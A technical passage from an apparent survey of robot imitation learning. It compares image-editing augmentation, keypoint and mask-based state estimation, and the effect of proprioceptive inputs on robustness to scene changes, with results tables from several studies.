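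An ablation with the simplest of the three policies shows why RoboSaGA also alters the important pixels. One variant completely replaced the low-saliency regions and left the rest untouched. With extra objects, the variant and RoboSaGA both lost 0.06, but with new backgrounds the variant lost 0.55 and RoboSaGA lost 0.13.

When a real robot was tested on putting a toy in a cup, new backgrounds and extra objects caused an average drop of 0.71 with crops, 0.18 with random overlays and 0.05 with RoboSaGA. Random overlays gave most of RoboSaGA's improvement over crops and needed almost no extra computation. Computing RoboSaGA's saliency maps can take about 1.5 times as long as training itself, although reusing old maps cut augmentation time by two thirds.

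Saliency is also an imperfect guide because it reflects what the policy uses, which may not be what determines the right action. If a policy has learned to rely on the background, its saliency map will partly protect that background from the overlay. RoboSaGA trains for ten epochs before it adds any overlays, which could give such a shortcut time to form. The shortcut would be hard to spot by inspecting the maps, because they often differ from what a person would expect. For example, the saliency moved away from a nut while the robot was lifting it.

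### Backgrounds that agree across cameras

Image-generation models can replace the background with a realistic one. But if a model edits every frame separately, the room may change from one moment to the next, and two cameras may show different rooms. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, avoid this by generating each scene once and reusing it:

1. Software works out the robot's outline in each image from its joint angles and the camera calibration. A segmentation model finds the task objects and the work surface.
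2. For each fixed camera, the software takes the median of every pixel over time, leaving out the robot and the task objects. This recovers most of the empty scene.
3. An image-generation model redraws that scene as a new work surface and a surrounding room.
4. The software renders the new scene from each camera's recorded position and pastes the original robot and objects on top.

After fine-tuning on 1,793 real demonstrations of three tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 66.7% of trials in familiar scenes but only 18.0% when the researchers added irrelevant objects, so broad pretraining had not made it robust. They then trained another policy on the same demonstrations, but replaced half of them with edited versions.

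| Task | Familiar scene | Extra objects | Steel instead of wooden surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on saucer | 86% → 72% | 16% → 52% | 78% → 80% |
| Folding a towel | 68% → 88% | 26% → 52% | 54% → 94% |
| Flower in vase | 46% → 70% | 12% → 32% | 20% → 28% |
| All three | 66.7% → 76.7% | 18.0% → 45.3% | 50.7% → 67.3% |

Each pooled figure comes from 150 rollouts, so chance differences between rollouts cannot plausibly explain the improvement with extra objects. The study trained only one policy per task and recipe, so it is less certain how much the results would vary between training runs. The fall on the cup task in familiar scenes could be due to chance, but it is a reason to retest the original conditions after adding edited data. Even with the edits, extra objects caused many failures.

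Augmentron took 0.47 hours on eight H100 GPUs to process 30 minutes of recordings from four cameras, or 0.93 times the length of the recordings. RoboEngine, an earlier method that generates backgrounds frame by frame, took 16.28 times their length. At these rates, making one edited copy of the full 9.16 hours of recordings would take about 8.5 hours with Augmentron and 149 hours with RoboEngine.

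It is less clear how much realism contributes. Tandon and colleagues also tried corrupting everything outside the masks with random static, large pixels, blur, blackout or colour jitter, which needs masks but no image generation. The results below are from longer training runs that kept all the real recordings.

| Added data | Familiar scene | Extra objects | Steel surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentron | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
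| RoboEngine | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Noise outside the masks | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

In the condition with extra objects, noise did about as well as RoboEngine, and it did somewhat better in the other two conditions. Augmentron did best, but it added two edited copies of the data while the others added one. The experiment also did not separate the effect of consistency between cameras from the effects of better masks or more varied scenes.

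RoboAug suggests that edited images do not always need to be consistent over time. It generates a new background for each image without trying to match the previous frame. For each task, Wang and colleagues added 250 edited recordings to 50 real ones and trained policies that used a single outside camera. They tested the policies with new backgrounds, new lighting and extra objects together. Average success rose from 0.09 to 0.47 on one robot, from 0.16 to 0.60 on another and from 0.19 to 0.67 on a humanoid. Consistency probably matters more for policies that compare images from several cameras or successive frames.

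RoboAug also adds a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to give the same object similar features in different images and different objects dissimilar ones. On two tasks, success was 0.15 with neither this loss nor new backgrounds, 0.33 with the loss alone, 0.55 with new backgrounds alone and 0.68 with both. Better masks may also have helped, though with 40 rollouts per figure, chance could explain the differences in success. Success was 0.55 with masks from an automatic detector, 0.68 when a person had marked the objects in one frame per task, and 0.75 with hand-annotated masks throughout.

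### Recolouring the task objects

When an editing method leaves the task objects unchanged, the policy sees only the objects the operator used, such as one particular mug. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead redraws the whole video. It reduces each frame to an edge map, then uses a video model to generate new colours and materials within the outlines, for both the external and wrist cameras.

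If an edit turns a red cube blue, the instruction "pick up the red cube" no longer matches the image, so ReShoot rewrites the instruction too. In a test with 43 demonstrations of a red cube, a policy trained only on the recordings delivered a blue cube in 0 of 21 attempts when a red one lay beside it. Adding a blue version of each demonstration raised this to 9 of 21. On another robot, trained only on black objects, recolouring raised success with new colours from 0 of 40 attempts to 19 of 40.

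Editing recorded images requires knowing which changes leave the correct action unchanged. Turning a green tomato red, for example, could change whether a robot should pick it. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026), a study of agricultural robots, uses domain knowledge to edit the task-relevant regions as well as the background.

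Edited recordings work best alongside real ones. On the standard LIBERO tasks, Kim and colleagues measured 96.9% success with real recordings, 96.5% with an equal mix of real and edited recordings, and 77.0% with edited recordings alone. The edited images only approximate the real ones, and the rewritten instructions differ from those in the test. In RoboAug's tests on stacking bowls, about five edited recordings for each real one worked best, and performance fell when there were more than 15 for each real one.

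### Learning from images without actions

Camera position is harder to edit than colour, because a new viewpoint reveals surfaces that the original image does not show. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, found that a generative model could produce views rotated by around 30° but failed at larger angles. They therefore rendered static simulated scenes from many viewpoints and with different lighting and clutter, without needing to simulate how objects move.

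Most of these images have no recorded action, but they can still train the policy's image encoder, through extra terms in the loss:

L_total = L_BC + λ_align L_align + λ_ext L_ext + λ_box L_box.

L_BC is the behaviour cloning loss on the real demonstrations, and each λ sets the weight of an extra term. For two images o and o′, the alignment loss is

‖f(o) − f(o′)‖² if they show the same state,

max(0, 0.5 − ‖f(o) − f(o′)‖²) if they show different states.

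Here f is the encoder followed by a small network. The upper line pulls two views of the same mug position together. Alone, it would let the encoder give every image the same features, so the lower line pushes different states apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5.

L_ext uses a separate small network, g, on the same encoder and trains g(o) − g(o′) to match the change in camera position and angle between the two images. The encoder must therefore retain information about the viewpoint, even though f's output should not depend on it. L_box trains the encoder to locate the important objects in the image.

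With ten variations of each state, the success rate under a changed perspective rose from 0.27 with 100 simulated environments to 0.43 with 10,000. With 10,000 environments, increasing the variations per state from five to 20 raised the success rate from 0.38 to 0.48. On average, doubling the number of environments added about 0.02, while doubling the number of variations added about 0.05. These results suggest that, for a fixed amount of rendering, adding variations of each state helps more than adding environments.

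The images helped much less without the extra losses. Yang and colleagues added part of the DROID dataset to the demonstrations for two tasks. Under changed perspectives, ordinary behaviour cloning on the combined data reached 0.20 and 0.30, while training on the same data with the extra losses reached 0.60 and 0.70.

### Changing the view and the action together

Reaching the mug from a new starting position requires a different movement, which none of these edits provides. *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) generates the new movement and the matching images together. An operator films the scene with a camera mounted on a hand-held gripper, then demonstrates the task. Software reconstructs the scene in 3D and picks a new starting pose. It plans a smooth, collision-free path from there to the gripper's recorded pose just before contact, and renders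 what the camera would see along the way. It leaves the recorded contact unchanged.

When augmentation alters the recorded actions, it has to alter the images too. Even a small wrist movement changes a wrist camera's view considerably, so the original image no longer fits the new action. In a simulated task with a wrist camera, altering only the actions raised average success by 29 percentage points over no augmentation, while altering both the actions and the images raised it by 56.

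When a real robot had to serve a cup starting from unfamiliar views, this augmentation raised its success rate by 55 points. The researchers also inserted virtual obstacles into the reconstructed scenes and planned paths around them. With real obstacles on the table, the robot's successes rose from 1 in 20 attempts to 20 in 20, although the operator had never demonstrated how to avoid an obstacle. A policy trained only with new starting poses succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts.

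This is layout shift, which image editing alone cannot address. The generated paths also cover positions that the gripper might drift into, so they can reduce some policy-induced shift, as can action noise and corrective labels. But the method assumes a static scene, so it cannot generate a recovery from a mug tipping over. Rendering quality also limits the method. Success stopped improving once the starting views differed from the recorded ones by more than about 50°.

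A related method moves the objects. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *R2RDreamer*, apply the same 3D transformation T to the object's visible points P and to the gripper poses A that handle it:

P̂ = TP and Â = TA.

If the mug moves 10 cm, the grasp moves with it. A video model then fills in the parts of the scene that the original camera could not see. Policies trained on one demonstration succeeded 3% of the time at new object positions, averaged over four real tasks and two types of policy. Adding edited copies of that demonstration raised success to 29%. Fifteen real demonstrations gave 26% and thirty gave 48%, so the edits replaced some of the recording work but did not match thirty real demonstrations.

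### Which shifts editing can cover

Training a policy with variety in one aspect of a scene does not necessarily make it robust to changes in another. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, 2025) tested this in simulation by varying one factor at a time during training. The table gives average success over six tasks.

| Changed in the test | Nothing varied in training | Camera varied | Light varied | Table texture varied | Table height varied |
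|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Light | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Table texture | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Table height | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The table gives little support for Wang's conclusion that the factors reinforce one another. Varying one factor helped mainly when that same factor changed, and varying the camera halved success under changed light. None of the purely visual variations helped much with changes in table height, which changes the movement the arm has to make.

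ReShoot gives more reason to expect benefits beyond the edited factors. On a sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks, it improved success by 22.5 points under changed camera positions, although its edits never moved the camera, and by 12.1 points under image noise. It did not improve success under changed lighting, even though many of the edits were meant to alter lighting. Its benefits may have spread further than in the simulated study because it started from a pretrained VLA and changed many aspects of the image at once. An engineer still has to test each expected change separately.

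Image editing is therefore a remedy for sensing shift, and it is most reliable for the factors that the edits vary. Layout shift requires new actions as well as new images. Editing images and actions together can also cover small deviations from the operator's path, but not the states that follow an unrecorded contact. Neither approach helps with faults that leave the image unchanged, such as miscalibrated commands.

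## Giving the policy an estimated state instead of pixels

Editing recorded images trains a policy to tolerate new tablecloths and lamps. State-based conditioning instead keeps the tablecloth out of the policy's input. The right action in the mug task depends on the positions of the mug, tray and gripper, so a separate program can estimate those positions from the camera image and pass only those numbers to the policy.

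### From observation to state to action

Behaviour cloning from images learns a single function from o to a. State-based conditioning splits it in two. An estimator turns o into an estimate ŝ of the task state, and the policy chooses a from ŝ. Let q(ŝ | s) be the distribution of estimates when the true state is s. The whole system then acts on states as

π_test(a | s) = ∫ π(a | ŝ) q_test(ŝ | s) dŝ.

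The earlier formula for image policies has the same form, but here the images affect the robot's actions only through q. If new lighting leaves q unchanged, the robot behaves as before in every state, however different the images look. But if the lighting shifts the mug's estimated position by 3 cm, the gripper closes 3 cm off target, because the sensing shift still reaches the policy through the estimator.

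Separating the estimator from the policy helps because the two can learn from different data. The policy needs demonstrations, but the estimator can build on a vision network trained on a wide variety of images. The policy also has fewer irrelevant cues to pick up. Five points in space are 15 numbers, whereas a 320 by 240 colour image has about 230,000.

An estimator can have a short output and still not be robust. Some image policies compute keypoints internally, and *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) measured how far these keypoints moved between two simulated images that differed only in lighting. They drifted by 0.215 on average in a standard policy, compared with 0.090 in a network designed to cope with changes in light.

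A weak estimator can make a good policy perform badly. In *Geometry-Aware Policy Imitation*, Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2025) built a policy that finds the demonstrations closest to the current state and blends their actions. The policy represents the scene separately from choosing an action, so they could change the state estimator and leave the rest alone. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the policy scored 87 when a small network trained on the task estimated the block's pose, and 41 when the pose came from an off-the-shelf segmentation model followed by a pose estimator.

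Estimates that are good in simulation can be poor on a real robot. In *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies*, a 2026 study of pushing objects, replacing estimated poses with true ones improved results only marginally in simulation, which used three cameras. On the real robot, which had one camera, errors in the estimated pose were a major source of failure. An engineer can check for this before training a policy by putting the mug at measured positions under several lamps and comparing the estimates with the measurements.

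### Keypoints from one marked image

Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, describe each object by a few keypoints, which together capture its position and orientation. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A person takes one image from a demonstration and marks three to six points on each object. The points should be spread out and rarely hidden, with one near the place where the gripper makes contact, such as the heel of a shoe.
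2. Software finds the same points in every other image. A pretrained vision network gives each pixel a descriptor, a list of numbers that characterises what is there, and the software picks the pixel whose descriptor is most similar to that of the marked point.
3. A depth camera measures the distance to that pixel, and the camera's calibration converts the result into a 3D position.
4. A diffusion policy receives the 3D points and the gripper's pose. It produces a chunk of 16 actions, and the robot executes the first eight.

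The third step places a point at depth d in image column u at a distance x = d(u − c)/f to the side of the camera's axis, where c is the central column and f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 600 and the mug is 1 m away, a 6-pixel error in the match puts the point 1 cm off. The error can be much larger if the match falls outside the mug's edge, because the camera then measures the depth of the table behind the mug. Lips and colleagues advise marking points a little inside the outline.

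The second step has two variants. In instance matching, a detector outlines each object from a written prompt, and the software searches only within the outline. In tracking, the software matches the points in the first image, and a separate model then follows them from frame to frame.

Training on keypoints still needs augmentation. Lips and colleagues added about 1 mm of noise to the points, and also shifted and rotated the points and recorded actions together. On two tasks, success was 42% without augmentation, 80% with noise alone, 70% with shifts and rotations alone, and 77% with both. Moving coordinates takes only arithmetic, whereas R2RDreamer needed a video model to redraw the scene after moving an object.

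A short state description can contain shortcuts too. In one experiment, the policy also received scores for how closely each point matched the reference descriptors, and success fell from 85% to 7%. The researchers suspect that the network used the scores to memorise the demonstrations, because the scores stay the same when data augmentation moves the points and actions. Without the augmentation, success rose to 65%.

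### Keypoints, masks and images on real robots

Lips and colleagues ran more than 2,000 rollouts on two robot arms, covering five tasks: placing a shoe, a mug and a computer mouse, dropping a pen in a box, and tilting a bottle over a cup. For each task they recorded 50 demonstrations in about an hour, using two different objects in the same scene. They compared keypoints as policy inputs with ordinary images and with S²-Diffusion, a method that gives the policy a depth map and a mask of the relevant objects.

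| Policy input | Familiar conditions | New objects | Changed scene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74% | 56% | 10% | 47% |
| Depth with masks | 80% | 74% | 66% | 73% |
| Keypoints matched in the whole image | 88% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| Keypoints matched within outlines | 76% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Tracked keypoints | 76% | 74% | 74% | 75% |

Each figure in the first three columns comes from 50 rollouts. In the changed scenes, which had extra objects and a different background colour, the policy succeeded 35 times with matched keypoints and five times with images. Under familiar conditions the counts were 44 and 37, a difference that chance could explain. Keypoints therefore help mainly by protecting the policy against sensing shift. They did about as well as depth with masks, and took about 80 ms per action chunk compared with 540 ms.

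The image policy in this comparison was trained with random crops, noise and colour jitter, but not with edited backgrounds like those of Augmentron and RoboAug. Lips and colleagues recommend testing whether the gap persists against a policy trained with such backgrounds. They also used no wrist cameras, which can help image policies generalise.

A policy that acts on keypoints depends heavily on the vision network that finds them. When the robot had to place a shoe in a changed scene, it succeeded nine times in ten with keypoints from RADIO and two in ten with keypoints from DIFT. The image policy succeeded three times in ten, so DIFT's keypoints gave no protection against the change. DIFT matched points very accurately when they were fully visible, but made more mistakes when objects were partly hidden or the scene had changed. Restricting its search to the shoe's outline raised the result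 to five in ten.

### Hidden, drifting and false keypoints

The most common failure with every type of input was an imprecise grasp, even when the keypoints looked accurate. Other failures came from the keypoints. If the gripper covers the heel of the shoe, matching still returns the most similar pixel, which is now somewhere else. A tracker handles short interruptions better, but its points drift if something hides the object for too long or the first match was poor. They can also jump to another object of the same kind that passes in front.

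When the robot had to handle two pens or two shoes, the detector sometimes mistook an irrelevant part of the scene for the second object and placed keypoints on it. Raising the detector's confidence threshold does not reliably prevent these false detections, because a partly hidden pen can score lower than a distractor.

The most severe weakness appeared when objects could lie at any angle. In the main experiments, Lips and colleagues kept objects within 30° of a standard orientation. They then repeated the pen and mouse tasks without this limit, running 60 rollouts per method.

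| Policy input | Within ±30° | Within ±180° |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 52% | 47% |
| Depth with masks | 77% | 70% |
| Matched keypoints | 77% | 35% |
| Tracked keypoints | 67% | 48% |

Lips and colleagues attribute the keypoint policy's drop to the vision networks, whose descriptors change too much when an object turns. The wider task also required the gripper to approach the object from the demonstrated side, but the image policy had the same requirement and lost only five points.

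*Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing keypoints. A surgical robot had to place a peg on a vertical stick. Because its joint readings were unreliable, it used five keypoints on its instrument for guidance.

| Keypoints during the rollout | Successes |
|---|---|
| All five | 9 of 10 |
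| All five, with noise of 5 pixels | 8 of 10 |
| Two missing | 3 of 10 |
| Four missing | 0 of 10 |

The policy had trained with noisy inputs, which probably helps explain why noise did little harm. But when Lips and colleagues removed keypoints at random during training, performance fell significantly on some tasks. The surgical tracker is also fragile under large changes in lighting, so the sensing shift can still reach the policy through the tracker's estimates.

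Moving the camera remains a problem. Yan and colleagues used keypoints in image coordinates, which change whenever the camera moves. Turning the camera by 10° reduced success from 19 in 20 to 8 in 20, compared with 3 in 20 for a policy trained on images. They had also varied the camera's pose during training, so keypoints may not explain the whole difference. Points in the robot's coordinates stay correct if somebody recalibrates the camera after moving it, but an unnoticed 2° turn shifts every point 1 m away by about 3.5 cm.

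### Keypoints on new objects

In the study by Lips and colleagues, policies given matched keypoints succeeded in 68% of rollouts with new objects, compared with 56% for policies given images, which is weak evidence of an advantage for keypoints. In *KEYGEN*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in simulation. They trained each policy on a single object, such as one mug, and tested it on 12 others of the same category in random positions and orientations.

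KeyGen needs no marked image. Four depth cameras record the scene, and software keeps only the points on the relevant objects. A classifier then chooses one of 24 rotations to bring the object into a standard orientation, which addresses the weakness with turned objects directly. Next, a network computes each keypoint k_i as a weighted average of the object's surface points p_j:

k_i = Σ_j w_ij p_j, with w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1.

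The network learns these weights from 30 objects per category. Its loss is low when the keypoints lie apart, stay near the surface, cover the whole object, and match across two partial scans of it. Finally, the software rotates the keypoints back to the object's actual orientation and passes them to the policy with the surface points.

| Success with new objects | Pouring from a mug | Putting away a knife | Stacking bowls |
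|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five other methods | 24.1% | 35.4% | 57.9% |
| KeyGen using the whole scene | 29.6% | 32.5% | 44.2% |
| KeyGen without keypoints | 45.0% | 59.2% | 67.5% |
| KeyGen | 56.3% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

With other methods, the robot often grasped the mug's rim instead of its handle. Removing the keypoints lowered KeyGen's performance by 6 to 13 percentage points, while keeping the rest of the scene in the input lowered it by 27 to 39. Cropping to the relevant objects therefore contributed more than the keypoints. On the object used in training, the policy without keypoints did at least as well as the full method, so keypoints helped only with new objects.

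On a real robot, KeyGen succeeded in roughly 75% to 85% of attempts with new cups and shoes, while the best alternative succeeded in about 65%. With 30 attempts per task, that difference could be due to chance. Each new category needs its own classifier, trained on 3D models of objects in that category.

### Masks, depth and what they leave out

Some tasks involve things that have no natural keypoints, such as scribbles on a whiteboard. *S²-Diffusion* (Yang, Welle and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the policy a simplified image. A segmentation model produces masks of the relevant things from a written description such as "coffee mug", and the software merges the masks by keeping the highest value at each pixel. A second network estimates depth from the same colour image, so the method needs no depth camera. The depths are relative, not in metres, and the software rescales them to keep them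 consistent between scenes.

The policy receives the mask and the depth map in place of colour and texture. An image policy trained to wipe red scribbles failed on green ones, even though both needed the same movement. With masks and depth, a wiping skill could transfer to other colours, and a scooping skill could transfer from rice to cereal.

Discarding most of the image is risky if the discarded part matters. If the mask covers only a can and its target, a policy that receives nothing else can't avoid an obstacle between them. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, therefore use masks to highlight regions instead of removing the others. Let F(u, v) be the vision network's features at image location (u, v), P(u, v) a code for that location, and M_r(u, v) a mask that is 1 on object r and 0 elsewhere. The policy's encoder then works with

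S(u, v) = F(u, v) + P(u, v) + Σ_r M_r(u, v) e_r,

where e_r is a learned marker for object r. A faulty mask puts the marker in the wrong place but doesn't erase the mug from the image.

In seven simulated settings, this raised the average success rate from 41.0% to 59.7% with irrelevant objects in the scene, and from 50.7% to 60.7% with new object positions. To handle new colours, Qi and Yang also painted the masked objects in random colours during training. That version succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative. However, the background remains in the input, so the policy can still learn to rely on it.

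Organising features by object may also help with layout shift. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) compared two ways of using the same frozen vision network. Assigning a separate set of features to each object did 22.4% better with new object and goal positions than using features from the whole image. But mask-based methods need a source of masks, and *MaskWAM* (2026) notes that extracting reliable ones automatically from cluttered real scenes is still difficult.

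### Learning which entries to ignore

A detector may list every object on the table without indicating which ones matter. If the operator always laid a spoon close to the mug, a policy could learn to follow the spoon. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, let the policy learn which entries of such a list to ignore. They multiply the state s by a matrix M before it reaches the policy, and train both together with the usual behaviour cloning loss:

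L = Σ ½‖π(Ms) − a‖².

The entries in each row of M are positive and add up to 1, so giving more weight to one part of the state takes weight away from the others. M is the same for every observation. Parekh and colleagues argue that the task determines which entries matter, and that a mask computed from each new image would give irrelevant details another way to influence the policy.

Their own two-entry example shows how this works. Let s₁ be the mug's position, which determines the expert's action, and let s₂ = s₁ + ε be the spoon's, where ε varies from one demonstration to the next with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A row with weights w and 1 − w gives

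z = ws₁ + (1 − w)(s₁ + ε) = s₁ + (1 − w)ε.

If the right action is to move to s₁ and the policy moves to z, its mean squared error is (1 − w)²σ². Training therefore pushes w towards 1, where the spoon's position no longer affects the action. If somebody later puts the spoon 10 cm away from the mug, a policy with w = 0.5 misses by 5 cm, while one with w = 1 doesn't miss.

The method cannot learn w if the spoon lay in exactly the same place relative to the mug in every demonstration, because σ is then zero and every value of w gives the same loss. As in the two-by-two example, the remedy is to vary the demonstrations. In small datasets, ε may vary very little, and Parekh and colleagues warn that the mask may then keep irrelevant entries. TransMASK does not use rollouts or expert answers, which the mask search of de Haan and colleagues can use to correct such a mistake.

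In simulation, the robot trained at a wooden table with irrelevant blocks on it, then worked at a marble one in changing light. TransMASK beat the other methods in most comparisons, but every policy's success rate fell by at least 45%. The state included ordinary image features as well as object outlines, and the mask reduced the weight of the image features but did not eliminate it. On a real robot, after the researchers covered the table with a white sheet, TransMASK did significantly better than plain behaviour cloning but only slightly better than CLASS, which had trained on both tables. The size of the overall benefit is unclear because the paper gives the improvement in changed scenes as at least 30% in one place and about 9% in another.

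### When the state is right and the policy is still weak

Even with a perfect description of the state, a policy must still choose the action. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) reuse an expert policy π* for this instead of training a new policy. The expert was already trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the exact positions and velocities of all objects are available. They freeze the expert and train only an estimator, which computes the missing entries of the state from the last four frames of each camera, the robot's own sensor readings and the goal.

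The estimator has two possible losses. The state loss L_s compares the estimate ŝ with the true state s, and the action loss L_a compares the expert's response to the estimate with its recorded action a*:

L_s = E[(1/d) Σ_i ((ŝ_i − s_i)/σ_i)²]

L_a = E[‖π*(ŝ) − a*‖²].

Here d is the number of estimated entries and σ_i the usual spread of entry i. Let e = ŝ − s be the estimation error and J the matrix of derivatives of the expert's action with respect to those entries. For small errors, the action changes by about Je, so

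L_a ≈ E[eᵀJᵀJe].

The action loss is thus a state loss that weights each error by its effect on the action.

Suppose the state has two entries, the mug's sideways position and its handle angle, each measured in units of its usual spread. The expert's next sideways movement changes by 1 per unit of position and by 0.1 per unit of angle, so J = (1, 0.1).

| | Error in position | Error in angle | L_s | L_a |
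|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Estimator B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The two estimators have the same state loss, but B's action loss is almost 12 times as high. Large errors can also cancel out in the action loss. With errors of 0.1 in position and −1 in angle, L_a is zero even though the estimated angle is badly wrong.

Shcherba and colleagues combine the losses as (1 − p)L_s + pL_a, where p rises from 0 to 1 during training. The early emphasis on L_s matters because J is informative only if the estimates are close to states the expert has encountered. Almost every run trained on L_a alone failed. In the sphere-moving task, one of three such runs reached 94.6% success, while the other two stayed below 6% and had position errors of several metres. The successful run had a median position error of 0.83 cm, compared with 1.37 cm for training on L_s alone.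 This suggests that L_a is a good objective, but that training from random initial weights rarely reaches its minimum.

The researchers compared the method with imitation in five simulated tasks. All the learners had the same 10,000 expert episodes, though the imitation learners used only the successful ones.

| Task | Best imitation from images | Imitation from the true state | Estimator, L_s only | Estimator, both losses | Expert with the true state |
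|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a sphere with the arm | 49.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Pushing a cube | 6.1% | 45.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Rolling balls through a spiral maze | 36.4% | 23.6% | 90.0% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| Rolling balls on an open tray | 11.5% | 4.4% | 28.9% | 64.1% | 84.6% |
| Turning a cube in the hand | 0.7% | 0.4% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 82.6% |

In the last task, a robot hand has to turn a cube to a given pose. The frozen expert succeeded in 79% of attempts with the estimator trained only on L_s, while the best imitation from images succeeded in under 1%. Imitation from the true state also failed, so poor perception can't explain the gap, and state inputs alone aren't enough to make imitation work. Even a larger network with three times as much training reached only 7.0%, although the expert's action is an exact function of the state. A likely reason is policy-induced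 shift, since a successful expert's recordings contain few recoveries, while the frozen expert has learned to recover through practice.

Some of the other gaps mostly reflect slow learning. With three times as much training, imitation from the true state rose from 23.6% to 83.2% in the maze and from 85.0% to 93.3% with the sphere. The maze's state description also left out the walls, covering only the balls and their goals, and the image policies did better with the standard amount of training. *VOKE* (2026), which estimates the motion of a cube in a robot hand from video, also examines what to include in the state. Adding velocity and acceleration to the pose helped the policy even when the estimates were noisy.

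These five comparisons used the same rendering for training and testing, so they don't measure robustness to sensing shift. For the cube-pushing task, Shcherba and colleagues trained another estimator on images with varied backgrounds, lights and materials. With it, the policy succeeded in 99.2% of attempts in simulated scenes with new backgrounds and in 19 of 25 attempts (76%) on a real arm. The main difference on the real arm was in the physics. The cube often turned too far or not far enough, which a better state estimate would not have changed.

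The method needs a simulator and an expert that acts on the state. Using L_a also requires derivatives of the expert's actions. Fifty demonstrations recorded by remote control would provide examples of good actions, but not a function that computes an action from the estimated state.

### Cloth, grains and liquids

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid mug. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) describes a cloth about 38 cm across by the positions of 64 points on it. With the positions of two grippers, the full state has 198 numbers. Folds hide many of the points, so the estimator assumes that each row of points forms a straight line across the cloth. This assumption is reasonable for a simple fold but not for a crumpled cloth.

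More computation can't fully solve state estimation, because the image may not contain enough information to determine the state. If a mug's handle faces away from the camera, the visible part of the mug still shows where the handle must be. But *ClothAtlas* (2026) points out that nothing in the current image of a garment determines where a hidden point has gone. Many states then share one observation, and an estimator can at best infer the point's position from prior knowledge of garments or from earlier images. Stretchy bands pose a similar problem, and *Implicit Neural-Representation Learning for Elastic Deformable-Object Manipulations* (2025) reports that full twists make descriptions of their state much less consistent.

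Slow estimation is another obstacle. According to *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026), gathering the data for a full 3D reconstruction can take up to a minute, and any disturbance makes the result obsolete. But some cloth tasks need much less than the full state. *CLASP* (2025) uses semantic keypoints, which mark meaningful parts of a garment, as a general description for handling clothes. Folds and hidden parts still make these points hard to find.

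A camera can't track the individual parts of a liquid or a pile of grain. A summary may be enough, such as the level in the cup for pouring or a mask of the rice for scooping. The container can also be hard to detect, because depth cameras don't work well on transparent or reflective objects. The bottle task of Lips and colleagues avoided these difficulties because an attempt counted as successful once the robot had tilted the bottle past horizontal above the cup, so the policy never had to estimate how much had flowed out.

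## Whether to give the policy its joint positions and camera pose

The state estimates in the previous section describe the objects on the table. In many robotics papers, however, "state" means proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles, gripper pose and gripper opening. Adding these readings to the images can make a policy worse, even though they are accurate and don't change with the lighting. They also contain no information about where the mug is. An engineer faces a similar choice about whether to give the policy the camera's pose.

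### A table raised by 10 cm

Suppose that in every demonstration the table is 80 cm high, and the gripper starts at a height of 110 cm and closes around the mug at 85 cm. Let z be the gripper's height and h the height at which it should close. If each movement covers a fixed fraction k of the remaining distance, the policy could learn either of two rules:

Δz = k(h − z) or Δz = k(85 − z).

The left-hand rule requires the network to estimate h − z from the images, while the right-hand rule needs only the reading of z. Because h was always 85 cm in the demonstrations, both rules reproduce them equally well, which makes the reading a shortcut like the background colour discussed earlier. If somebody raises the table by 10 cm, h becomes 95 cm and the tabletop is at 90 cm. The right-hand rule still sends the gripper to 85 cm, 5 cm below the tabletop.

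In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, all at a table height of 80 cm, and then changed the height.

| Proprioception | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Shifted by hand to match the table | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
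| Noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Removed | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Correcting one reading restored every success, even though the cameras still filmed a table at the wrong height. This is strong evidence that the reading caused the failures. Across the study's real tasks, removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions, but made almost no difference at familiar positions. ACT and Diffusion Policy showed the same pattern as π0.

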